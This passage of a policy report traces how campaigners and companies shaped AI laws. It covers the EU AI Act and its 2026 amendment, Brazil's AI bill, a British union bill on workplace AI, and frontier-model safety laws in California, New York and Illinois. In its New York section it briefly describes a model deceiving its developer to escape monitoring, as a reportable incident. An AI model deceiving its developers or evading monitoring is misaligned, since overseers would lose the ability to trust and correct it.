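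The original draft of the Act gave people affected by AI no rights of their own. The groups asked for a right to an explanation, a right not to be subject to systems that broke the law, and a complaints procedure that would require authorities to investigate. Under the Act, people can demand an explanation of a decision that seriously affects them, but only if the decision relied on a system on the high-risk list. The Act doesn't include the right not to be subject to unlawful systems. Anyone can complain to the national authority, but the authority only has to take the complaint into account. Iwańska and colleagues want campaigners to press authorities at least to answer.

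The Act also does not give individuals a general right to claim damages, the right that made the Illinois biometric law expensive for companies. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate law to make it easier to sue over harm from AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

### Migration and national security

The 2021 statement called for a ban on AI that profiles migrants or scores them as risks in ways that restrict the right to asylum. A year later 163 organisations repeated the demand in a statement on migrants' rights, listed in Access Now's *163 civil society organisation call on EU* (2022). The Parliament didn't adopt the ban, but it added migration-forecasting software to the high-risk list, as the groups had asked. Negotiators removed that addition in the trilogue. Risk scoring of individual migrants stayed on the list, where the Commission had put it.

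The groups also objected to an exemption for the EU's large databases, several of which hold fingerprints of asylum seekers and visa applicants. The final Act replaces the exemption with a deadline to comply by the end of 2030, more than six years after the Act became law.

The groups' 2021 demands didn't cover national security because the Commission's draft exempted only AI built or used exclusively for military purposes. Governments then extended the exemption to defence and national security. When the trilogues opened in July 2023, a new statement, Amnesty International's *EU Trilogues* (2023), asked negotiators to reject the wider exemption. According to EDRi's *Civil society calls on EU to protect people's rights* (2023), 150 organisations issued the statement. The Parliament's version didn't contain the wider exemption, but the final Act does.

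Governments argued that the EU's treaties leave national security to them. The groups feared that an agency could label ordinary surveillance as national security and escape the law. A court could still narrow the national security exemption, but Iwańska and colleagues point out that a direct challenge to the Act would need a member state's help, which they consider unlikely.

Iwańska and her co-authors conclude that civil society won "some significant improvements" and that the Act is full of exceptions, especially for policing and migration. The Act's clauses support both conclusions, though Iwańska and her colleagues work for a group that campaigned on the Act and might be expected to stress both their successes and what remains to be done.

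### What companies asked for

Industry concentrated on the high-risk list and on general-purpose models, which customers can adapt to many uses, like the ones behind ChatGPT. Neither the 2021 proposal nor the groups' statement included rules for such models. When governments and the Parliament began adding them, large developers argued that the duties should fall on whoever used a model for a risky purpose. OpenAI wrote in a 2022 paper for EU officials, which Time magazine later obtained, that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system.

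The Parliament's 2023 text required developers of these models to assess and reduce risks before release. More than 150 executives of European companies, including Siemens and Airbus, signed a letter that month warning that the rules would damage competitiveness. In November France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead of binding duties. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were start-ups that hoped to compete with the American developers.

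They got only part of what they wanted. Under the Act, all developers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open models. Developers whose models pose "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, ten times the level at which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would ban training. The rules on systemic risk are the Act's closest equivalent to the state laws on frontier developers that California and New York later passed.

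Companies did better on the high-risk list. They complained that it would cover trivial software, and both the Council and the Parliament added a test to filter it out. A provider can decide that a listed system isn't high-risk if, for instance, it performs only a narrow procedural task. A program that files job applications by date could qualify, but one that ranks applicants could not, because systems that profile people always count as high-risk. The distinction is sensible, but the provider makes the first judgement about its own product. The 150 groups had asked negotiators to drop the test and return to the Commission's simpler rule.

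### The amendment of July 2026

The main high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them as part of its Digital Omnibus package, mainly because the technical standards that companies needed to comply weren't ready. More than 40 European companies had asked for a two-year pause that summer. More than 120 civil society groups and unions urged the Commission to halt the whole package, which they saw as a retreat from rights they had just won.

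Legislators reached a deal in May 2026. They aimed to adopt it before 2 August, when the old rules would otherwise have started, according to the Parliament's statement in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. That deadline helped those who wanted a delay, because companies could say they were about to face rules without standards. The official journal published the amendment on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and it took effect three days later.

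According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, the EU AI Act's rules for listed uses such as hiring and policing now start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. The rules for AI inside regulated products such as machinery start in August 2028, a year late. The delay also covers the impact assessments that campaigners had won. NetLaw's *The EU's AI Act is already changing* lists registration among the other requirements the amendment affects.

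IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* notes that the amendment kept the Act's overall structure. The amendment also postponed the watermarking rules for AI-generated content and gave companies more freedom to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the Commission's AI Office gained a larger role in enforcement.

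The Parliament used the amendment to add two bans. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or material showing child sexual abuse. The Commission might have added such bans by itself under the updating procedure that the groups proposed in 2021. Instead, adding them took a full round of legislation, and the same law delayed most of the rest of the Act.

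### Brazil replaces its bill

Brazil's first AI bill, number 21 of 2020, set out principles and very few duties. CIVICUS's *Brazilian Civil Society's Long Fight for Human Rights in AI Governance* quotes the legal scholar Yasmin Curzi, who recalls that industry "really favoured" it because companies would have regulated themselves. The lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, passed it in September 2021.

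Civil society groups and academics then urged the Senate not to follow. Among them was the Rights in Network Coalition (Coalizão Direitos na Rede), a group of 51 organisations. In 2022 the Senate appointed a commission of legal experts to write a substitute bill, and held public hearings. The coalition sent the commission a written contribution that July instead of drafting a rival bill. The coalition called for regulation based on human rights and campaigned for a ban on facial recognition in public spaces.

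The commission's draft became Bill 2338 in May 2023, and the coalition published a letter of support the next month. The Senate passed an amended version in December 2024. Like the EU's law, it prohibits some systems, regulates high-risk ones closely and sets basic requirements for the rest. It requires impact assessments for high-risk AI and lets people contest decisions that significantly affect them and demand an explanation.

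Some of these clauses probably come more from the European model than from the coalition. The change of base text is better evidence of the coalition's influence, because the Senate set aside an industry-friendly bill that the other house had already passed. CIVICUS attributes the Senate's decision to pressure from civil society, though CIVICUS is itself an alliance of civil society groups.

Companies won several cuts before the Senate voted. Senators removed systems that recommend content, such as the software that picks posts for a social media feed, from the bill's list of high-risk systems. They also removed most references to "information integrity" and freedom of expression after technology companies and opposition members equated them with censorship. The bill prohibits live facial recognition in public but lets police use it to carry out arrest warrants and for several other purposes,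 so the coalition got much less than the ban it wanted.

The bill then went to the Chamber of Deputies, which had passed the weaker bill in 2021. In 2026, CIVICUS could give no date for the adoption of the Senate's bill. If the deputies change the text, it has to return to the Senate before the president can sign it. Under the Chamber's rules, bills from the Senate do not lapse after an election, so the deputies who take office in February 2027 could still vote on it.

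Curzi says that Microsoft, other AI companies and agricultural businesses have lobbied to weaken the bill. These companies can keep staff in Brasília, the capital, while most campaign groups work in other cities and have to pay for each trip there. In December 2025, three years after the commission finished its draft, the coalition was still asking for a bigger part in the debate.

### The British unions' bill

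The Trades Union Congress (TUC), a federation of British unions, published a manifesto on AI at work in 2021. Mick Whitley, a Labour member of Parliament, used it for a private member's bill. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Workers' Rights)* (2023) records the bill's introduction in May 2023. The bill went no further, but it encouraged the TUC to write a fuller one.

*The AI Bill project* (TUC, 2024) describes how two barristers, Robin Allen and Dee Masters, drafted the bill. They revised it after each of three advisory committee meetings between September 2023 and February 2024. The committee's members came from unions, universities, several political parties and techUK, the technology industry's trade association. The meetings let the drafters hear objections early but didn't commit members to the bill, because the TUC stated that the policy was its own. Allen and Masters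 told Computer Weekly that many people had called for controls on AI at work but nobody had "done the heavy lifting necessary to draft the legislation".

The TUC's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill* (2024) covers decisions that AI makes or supports if they could have legal or similarly significant effects on a worker. A warehouse that wanted software to identify slow workers for dismissal would first have to write a risk assessment describing the system, its data, its logic and the danger to workers' rights. It would have to share this with staff and consult their union at least a month before using the software, and repeat both steps every year. It would also have to keep a register of such systems that workers could read.

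A worker whom the software had marked as slow could ask for a written explanation and for a review by a trained person with the power to change the decision. The employer would have 28 days to answer each request. If it dismissed her by relying unfairly on the software, the dismissal would be automatically unfair, and the employer would have to prove that it had used the software fairly.

The TUC's bill would also have changed the burden of proof in workers' discrimination claims. Under current law, a rejected applicant must first show facts that suggest discrimination, which is difficult if the evidence is inside a program she has never seen. The bill would have made the employer show that neither it nor the software had discriminated. An employer that couldn't show this would still have had a defence if it hadn't built or modified the system, had audited it for discrimination at every stage,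 and had kept safeguards in place afterwards. This would have given employers a strong reason to pay for audits even if no inspector demanded them.

Other clauses would give unions anonymised data about their members and give employees a right to ignore work messages outside working hours. The clause on emotion recognition is narrower than the EU's, since it forbids the technology only in significant decisions that harm the worker.

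The draft still needed work. The maximum compensation for several breaches is left as "£xx". The clause that lets unions complain about a failure to consult cites two sections of an existing law instead of the new sections, so read literally, it would leave the new duty to consult without a penalty. Government lawyers would easily have corrected this, as somebody corrected the misplaced "and" in the Illinois biometric bill.

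### What became of the bill

The Conservative government of the time had no plans for AI legislation. Labour, which has close ties to the unions, won the July 2024 election. The TUC's *Make Work Pay* quotes Labour's promise that proposals for workplace surveillance would be subject to "consultation and negotiation" with unions or staff representatives. The promise resembles the consultation clause in the TUC's bill, but unions had many other ways to influence Labour.

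In June 2025 Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat in the House of Lords, proposed an amendment to Labour's Employment Rights Bill that would require employers to carry out "workplace AI risk and impact assessments". The TUC's bill uses almost the same name, but *Employment Rights Bill Probing Amendments* (2025), by the Institute for the Future of Work, traces the idea to the institute's own research. The institute, a charity, also sat on the TUC's advisory committee. Clement-Jones's amendment (UK Parliament, *Employment Rights Bill*) applies to systems that may significantly affect matters such as recruitment, pay or health, whereas the TUC's version applies to decisions with legal or similar effects.

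Ministers answered that they would consult on the subject. Parallel Parliament's *Employment Rights Bill* (2025) records that Clement-Jones proposed the amendment again in July and asked for details. It also records the complaint that the TUC and the institute had been working on this for four years. The bill became law that December without the surveillance rules, as Osborne Clarke's *Workplace surveillance technologies* confirms.

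The promised consultation ran from 8 July to 30 September 2026. The UK government's *Make Work Pay* (2026) sets out three options: a statutory code of practice, a legal duty to consult and negotiate, and plain guidance. It states no preference and says the government could also do nothing. The legal duty is closest to the TUC's bill, and both use the existing rules on mass redundancies as a model. The government worries that those rules suit a single event, while employers tend to introduce monitoring gradually through pilots and updates. The TUC's bill partly addresses this by requiring employers to repeat their consultation every year.

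A code would do much less, because nobody could sue an employer merely for ignoring it. A worker who won another claim, such as unfair dismissal, might receive up to 25% more, so an award of £20,000 could rise to £25,000. A colleague who was monitored in the same way but kept her job would get nothing.

The TUC's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (July 2026) still called on the government to enact the provisions of the unions' bill. British workers already had a right to human review of significant decisions made entirely by software, but that right predates the bill and doesn't cover decisions where a manager has real involvement.

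### Amending a text or offering a whole one

The European groups got parts of their text into a binding law and the TUC got none, but this doesn't show that amendments work better than whole bills. The Commission had already committed to a law, and the Parliament could change it. In Britain there was nothing to amend until the government introduced the Employment Rights Bill in late 2024, and the amendment Clement-Jones proposed the following June covered only risk assessments.

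Amendments take less work to write, and legislators can adopt them one at a time. The European groups published theirs seven months after the proposal, while the Parliament and the Council were still forming their positions. But they had to work within a law modelled on product safety rules, which deal mainly with the relationship between a manufacturer and a regulator. The TUC could start from the relationship between a worker and an employer, so it could use tribunals, unions and the burden of proof. Adding those to the EU's text clause by clause would have been very hard.

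The Brazilian coalition got a new base text with the authority of the Senate's own experts, without having to write it. But the coalition had little control over the contents, and it has since had to defend a bill that others keep weakening.

A complete draft wouldn't have saved the European clauses on policing, borders and national security, because the governments that wanted to keep those powers had to approve the law, as in India. Matching wording also proves little about influence here. The AI Act and the TUC's bill define AI in nearly identical terms because both took the definition from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

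### Clause by clause

The first table follows the European groups' demands. The demand on national security dates from 2023.

| Clause | Groups' demand, 2021 | Parliament, 2023 | Act, 2024 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live face recognition in public | Banned for everyone | Same | Banned for police, with exceptions | Weakened |
| Face recognition in recordings | Banned | Police only, with a judge's permission | Police need approval | Weakened |
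| Emotion recognition | Banned | Banned in policing, border control, work and education | Banned in work and education | Weakened |
| Impact assessments | All users of high-risk AI | Nearly all | Public services, credit scoring, some insurance | Weakened; delayed to December 2027 |
| Public register of uses | All high-risk uses | Public bodies and the largest online platforms | Public bodies, with police and border entries hidden | Weakened |
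| Complaints | Must lead to an investigation | Right to complain, and to go to court if ignored | Right to complain | Weakened |
| Profiling of migrants | Banned | High-risk | High-risk | Dropped |
| National security | No exemption | No exemption | Exempt | Dropped |

Brazil's bill is not yet law, so these outcomes are provisional.

| Clause | Coalition's position or earlier text | Senate's bill, December 2024 | Outcome so far |
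|---|---|---|---|
| General approach | Binding rules based on rights | Same | Kept |
| Facial recognition in public | Banned | Live use banned, with wide exceptions for police | Weakened |
| Systems that recommend content | High-risk | Not listed | Dropped |

For Britain, the comparison is with the law as it stood when the consultation closed.

| Clause | TUC bill, 2024 | Law in September 2026 | Outcome |
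|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Before AI is used for significant decisions, then yearly | Older duty to assess risks to personal data | Dropped |
| Consulting unions | A month before use, then yearly | No specific duty | Dropped; under consultation in 2026 |
| Human review | Decisions that AI makes or supports | Older right, for fully automated decisions | Dropped |
| Proof of discrimination | Employer must disprove it | Worker must first show evidence | Dropped |
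| Unfair dismissal by AI | Automatically unfair | General rules only | Dropped |
| Union access to data | Anonymised data on members | Nothing | Dropped |
| Right to disconnect | Yes, unless staff agree otherwise or in an emergency | Nothing | Dropped |

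## 2024–2026: AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois

The British unions wrote a complete bill but had no government willing to introduce it. In California, campaign groups found a state senator, Scott Wiener, to carry two of their bills on the most capable AI models. The governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the first, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed a much narrower one, SB 53, a year later. New York and Illinois have since passed laws that reuse most of SB 53's wording. Illinois also requires a yearly audit by an independent body, which checks that a company follows its own safety rules and the law. California had cut this requirement.

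All three laws apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. The laws cover a company if it uses more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. This threshold is ten times the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. The strictest duties apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

### SB 1047

*SB 1047* (2024), a June staff analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists three groups as sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbies on risks from advanced AI; Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy; and Encode Justice, which is youth-led.

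The June text covered models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety plan. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause a "critical harm", such as a weapon that killed large numbers of people or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. The committee amended the bill to also require developers, from 2028, to get a certificate from an auditor accredited by a new state agency.

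The bill required developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, including those that hurt nobody but made a critical harm more likely, such as the theft of a model or the failure of its controls. It also barred developers from punishing employees who reported violations to the attorney general.

The attorney general could seek a fine of up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. For a model that cost $200 million, the maximum fines were $20 million and $60 million. If there was actual harm or an imminent threat, the attorney general could also ask a court to award damages to the people affected or order the model shut down.

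### The amendments and the veto

The Senate had passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to one. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it, as did OpenAI, Google and Meta. In August 2024 Wiener accepted amendments, several of which Anthropic, another leading developer, had requested. The amended bill required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm, replacing the earlier requirement of "reasonable assurance". The amendments also removed the agency that was going to accredit auditors and kept only a board.

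Fines also became harder to impose. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*, an analysis from July 2025, the final version penalised developers if their model caused death, injury, theft or damage, or posed an imminent risk to public safety. A developer that skipped its safety tests would probably have paid nothing if its model caused no such harm or risk. The maximum fine was still 10% for a first violation and 30% for later ones, but only of the cost of the computing power.

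Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI still opposed it, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

His main stated reason was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialised ones might turn out to be just as dangerous, he wrote, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and that it rested on too little evidence about how AI was developing. But he agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe".

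Newsom's complaint about large models is hard to reconcile with SB 53, which he signed a year later. SB 53 has the same computing threshold and reserves its main duties for companies with high revenue, so it focuses even more on the biggest developers. His request for evidence fits SB 53 better, because the law mostly makes companies produce information. That request also fits the law's omission of the ban on unsafe releases, the claims for damages and the percentage fines, the parts of SB 1047 that could have cost developers most.

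### The governor's experts

After the veto, Newsom asked a working group to propose a policy for frontier models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their final report, published in June 2025, called for developers to disclose how they manage risks, and for serious incident reporting, whistleblower protections and independent evaluation of models.

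The report compared AI developers with tobacco companies, which had known that smoking caused cancer and hidden it. But it argued that disclosure wasn't enough, because developers don't fully understand their own models. Outside evaluators are more numerous and varied than any company's staff and have no commercial ties to the company. The report also recorded objections that outside evaluation was a young field without agreed standards, and that evaluators struggled to get access to the models.

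Two of SB 53's three sponsors, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, had also sponsored SB 1047. The third was Secure AI Project, a group that works on AI safety legislation. In a letter to the committee that July, Secure AI Project and its allies matched each main part of the bill (published safety plans, a report on each new model, incident reports and whistleblower protection) to a recommendation in the working group's report. This was a sensible approach because the governor, who had just vetoed their last bill, would have found it awkward to reject the advice of experts he had chosen.

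The letter's recommendations didn't include audits, but the committee added an audit requirement to the bill on 16 July, as it had done with SB 1047. From 2030, a large developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it had substantially followed its safety plan and whether the plan was clear enough to determine that. The auditor would have sent a short summary to the attorney general.

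Committee staff compared a developer that assessed only itself to a student grading their own exam. They accepted that there were few qualified auditors, but thought a legal duty with over four years' notice would help create a market for their services. The committee passed the bill by ten votes to none.

### What went in September

The bill changed again on 5 September, about a week before the legislature finished for the year. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025) and dated 11 September, says the cuts were made "to address opposition concerns" and warns that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions.

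| | July 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Revenue of a large developer | Above $100 million | Above $500 million |
| Highest fine | $10 million | $1 million |
| Minor, unknowing breaches | Up to $10,000, with 30 days to fix the first | Up to $1 million, depending on severity |
| Theft of a model | Always reported | Reported if it leads to death or injury |
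| Risks from a company's internal use of its models | Published | Confidential summaries sent to the state |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees who work on safety risks |
| Changing which companies the law covers | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, after official advice |

The cut in fines was smaller than it looks. The $10 million maximum in the July text applied only to a company that had knowingly created a serious danger more than once. Both versions set a limit of $1 million for the first such offence, and the September text raised the limit for minor breaches. The Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and another trade group complained that a company could now owe $1 million for "a possible paperwork error", and asked for at least 60 days to fix mistakes.

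The narrower definition of an incident probably did more damage. Under July's version, a developer had 15 days to tell the attorney general if hackers copied a frontier model. Under September's, the theft alone didn't count, so the state might not learn of it until somebody used the stolen model to hurt people, when a warning would be much less useful.

Two changes also made it harder to find out whether a company was telling the truth. SB 53 forbids false statements about catastrophic risk, which auditors could have noticed, as could the outside specialists whom developers hire to attack their models and find weaknesses. The September text removed the auditors and took legal protection away from the specialists, leaving the company's own safety staff to notice false statements.

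### The case for taking the weaker bill

All three sponsors continued to support the bill. It still contained, in some form, the four parts that Secure AI Project had defended in its letter. According to the letter, companies had been managing these risks without any duty to tell the public about them, and even the reduced bill was an improvement on that. The sponsors' experience with SB 1047 must also have influenced them, because that stronger bill had not become law.

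Anthropic supported the September version. It wrote in its letter that SB 53 would turn practices that it and other developers already followed into legal duties, and that without such a law, competition might tempt companies to do less. This is a reasonable argument for a modest law, since a company can easily drop a voluntary promise when a rival gets ahead. If Anthropic already followed these practices, complying would probably burden it very little.

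The committee's own staff made the best arguments against the cuts. In July they wrote that the bill's goals would "necessarily require third-party verification", and in September they called the new enforcement scheme much more lenient than SB 1047's. A company now had to publish a plan and follow it or pay a fine, but no independent party would check whether it complied.

The concessions didn't satisfy most of the organised opposition either. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group still opposed the bill, and the Chamber of Commerce and TechNet would support it only with further changes. They objected, among other things, that it ignored small developers of risky models, and they could quote the governor's own working group on this point. Newsom still signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and his approval seems to have mattered far more than theirs.

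### New York signs one law and writes another

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores. According to the California committee's analyses, the act set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and gave developers 72 hours to report an incident. Like SB 1047, it banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

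In New York, a governor can sign a bill after legislators agree to pass changes to it, known as chapter amendments, the following year. This gives the governor much of the power of a veto without the embarrassment of vetoing the bill. Kathy Hochul's proposed amendments were a complete rewrite, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). She treated them as her best offer, the legislators refused to weaken the bill that much, and for a time neither side compromised.

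Hochul signed the act on 19 December, after legislative leaders won some improvements. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes both to pressure from the technology industry and to the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. In a memorandum cited in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul explained the changes by saying that the bill put broad duties on developers "without adequate specificity".

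Gounardes introduced the agreed text in January. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026) repeals everything the 2025 act added to the state's business law and replaces it with a new article. Most of the new article comes from California's SB 53. The definition of catastrophic risk, down to the crime of "theft by false pretense", and the list of ten subjects that a safety plan must cover are nearly word for word the same. Hochul signed the bill on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

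The differences from California's text are the best guide to what the legislators kept:

- Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.
- A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can write rules.
- Large developers can't operate in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay their share of the office's costs, under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026).
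- Fines reach $3 million for repeated violations, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*, though the limit for a first one is $1 million, as in California.
- A safety plan must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject. California asks only how the company "approaches" it.

The office may prove the most valuable of these because it can make the law stricter without another vote. California's legislature took a similar power away from the attorney general in September 2025.

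The 72-hour deadline is only a partial victory, because New York adopted California's narrow definition of an incident along with the rest of the text. The theft of a model still doesn't count unless someone dies or is injured. The main exception to the injury requirement is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, which counts if it clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe. Developers therefore have to report faster than in California, but about fewer events than SB 1047 would have covered.

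### Whether New York requires an audit

Accounts of the audit requirements differ. In July 2025, the California committee called audits arguably the most significant difference between the RAISE Act and SB 53. A year later, Dougherty (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* that New York required a single audit, when a company first became large enough for the law to apply.

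New York's statute does not require an outside audit. The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) requires a large developer to describe how it uses third parties to assess risks, and to report the extent of outside evaluators' involvement for each new model. A developer that used no outside evaluators could say so and still comply. None of the ten section headings in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) mentions audits. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) also finds no equivalent of the Illinois audit in New York or California law.

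The California committee cited print A, an early version of the RAISE Act, but the legislature passed print B. The comparison therefore shows that the bill once included audits, but not whether it still did in June 2025. The text that replaced the bill did not include them.

Gounardes evidently also thought the law lacked an audit requirement. In May 2026 he introduced the New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), which would require a yearly check by a "third party verifier". From 2029 only state-accredited verifiers could do the work, and the state could stop their staff from moving straight to jobs at the companies they had checked.

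The RAISE Act's headings don't mention whistleblowers either, although the early print of the bill protected employees and contractors. Workers at AI companies in New York have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

### Illinois brings audits back

Daniel Didech, a Democrat in the Illinois House, began trying to require audits before California's committee added them to SB 53. His first bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* of February 2025, would have made developers hire an auditor every calendar year and publish a risk assessment every 90 days. He tried again with the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, which combined audits of large developers with rules for chatbots.

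An audit requirement finally passed in SB 315, which Didech sponsored in the House and Mary Edly-Allen in the Senate. Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)* records that a floor amendment replaced the whole text of a bill introduced in January 2025. The Senate passed the new version on 21 May 2026 with five votes against, and the House passed it unanimously within about a week. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require third-party audits of AI models.

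The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* appears to be assembled from earlier texts. The definitions, safety plan and whistleblower section follow California's law. The 72-hour deadline, disclosure statement and $3 million fine follow New York's. By this point California's SB 53 was serving as a model bill, though it was written for one state.

The audit clause, the most demanding part of the Illinois law, probably derives from SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed. Illinois requires the auditor to assess the company's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel", a phrase from the final text of SB 1047. It also requires developers to keep the auditor's report for as long as a model is in use "plus 5 years". The RAISE Act as first enacted set the same unusual period for safety plans, according to Counsel Stack's *Transparency requirements regarding frontier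 model training and use*. California's deleted clause had specified just five years.

### What the auditor can do

From 1 January 2028, each large developer must hire an auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in AI safety, and to unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the law. The auditor must report whether the company substantially complied, describe any important failures and assess its internal controls. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

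Illinois's audit requirement is stronger than the clause California cut, which would have started two years later and sent only a summary to the attorney general. But the company chooses the auditor, who will presumably hope to be hired again. The company can also restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on its premises. Even the attorney general may receive only a redacted report, whereas SB 1047 would have let California's attorney general ask for unredacted records. An auditor who discovers a serious danger also lacks the law's whistleblower protection, because Illinois copied California's definition, which covers only the developer's own employees.

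The audit also checks only compliance. Scott Wisor of Secure AI Project, who helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that a company could follow its safety plan fully, pass the audit and still release something risky. He thinks the next step is for outsiders to evaluate the models themselves and judge whether they are ready.

A company that skips the audit faces a fine of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. For the smallest companies covered, with revenue of $500 million, those maximums are 0.2% and 0.6% of a year's revenue. Only the attorney general can sue. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that none of the three states' laws lets individuals sue, whereas Illinois's biometric law does. A developer might still do the audit to protect its reputation, especially if its rivals had all passed theirs.

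### Why the clause passed in Illinois

The most visible difference between the states is that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill. In California, Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 only a few days after the audit requirement was removed from the bill. One likely reason for the companies' support in Illinois is that an audit had become a smaller addition. By 2026 California already required them to write a safety plan, follow it and publish reports, and New York was about to do the same, so the Illinois bill mostly added a check on work they had to do anyway.

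OpenAI also had a reason to want a third law with the same wording. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told an Illinois Senate committee that the company preferred a federal law, but that "aligned frameworks" in the three states could set a national direction. Legislators estimated that the three states made up about 40% of the American AI market. A company worried about following fifty different state laws might well accept one extra clause if a third state then adopted a familiar text.

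A shortage of auditors doesn't explain the result well. It was the main practical objection in California, and the committee had answered it by delaying the requirement until 2030. Illinois allowed much less time, so if the shortage had been decisive, California's clause should have been easier to pass. TechNet made a similar objection in Illinois in May 2026, when its representative said that private auditors would be making "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The objection was still fair, but the companies that would have to hire the auditors were no longer making it.

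The governors may have mattered more. California's committee had approved audits unanimously, so the legislature wasn't an obvious obstacle there. The audit requirement was removed in the last weeks, as the bill was heading to Governor Newsom, who had vetoed its predecessor. Pritzker, by contrast, signed the Illinois bill while accusing Congress and the president of serving interests that profit from a lack of regulation. The timing in California is consistent with Newsom having asked for the removal, but the committee's analysis doesn't name who did.

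Events had also made the risks easier to imagine. Didech cited an AI-assisted attack on a town's water system and Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had considered too dangerous to release to the public because it could be used as a cyberweapon. Such cases probably made it easier to vote for the bill as a whole. They explain the audit clause less well, because Didech had proposed it more than a year before Mythos.

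The most likely explanation is that California and New York had already settled almost everything else. Opponents of the California bill could demand changes to a dozen clauses, and its sponsors had to decide which ones to give up. By the time Illinois considered its bill, most of those clauses were already law elsewhere and the largest developers had accepted them, so supporters could focus on audits. Secure AI Project worked on both bills and could apply what it had learned in California. But three states are too few to separate this effect from that of a friendlier governor or company support, and each of these factors probably made the others more likely.

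### Evidence on compliance

Only California's law is in force so far. The state's first report on incidents isn't due until 1 January 2027, and New York and Illinois will follow in 2028 and 2029. California's figures will be anonymous and combined, so readers won't be able to tell which company had an incident. If the report shows very few incidents, that could mean the models are safe, companies aren't reporting, or the narrow definition of an incident leaves out most of what goes wrong.

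Published safety plans are also weak evidence that the law is working, because by Anthropic's account several developers had them before SB 53. A better test will come when a company weakens its plan, because it will then face a new requirement to publish the changed version and a justification within 30 days.

It is harder for outsiders to see whether companies follow their plans. The Illinois audits should provide the first regular checks, unless Congress overrides the state laws before 2028. As a precaution, Illinois lets developers follow a federal standard in place of the state's rules only if that standard also requires independent audits.

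### Clause by clause

The table uses the June 2024 version of SB 1047 as the groups' draft. None of the three laws removes anyone's existing right to sue over harm.

| Clause | SB 1047, June 2024 | California, 2025 | New York, 2026 | Illinois, 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party audits | Required from 2028, by accredited auditors | None | None | Yearly from 2028 | Dropped; returned in Illinois |
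| Releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | No ban | No ban | No ban | Dropped |
| Liability for harm | Attorney general may seek damages for victims | Nothing new | Nothing new | Nothing new | Dropped |
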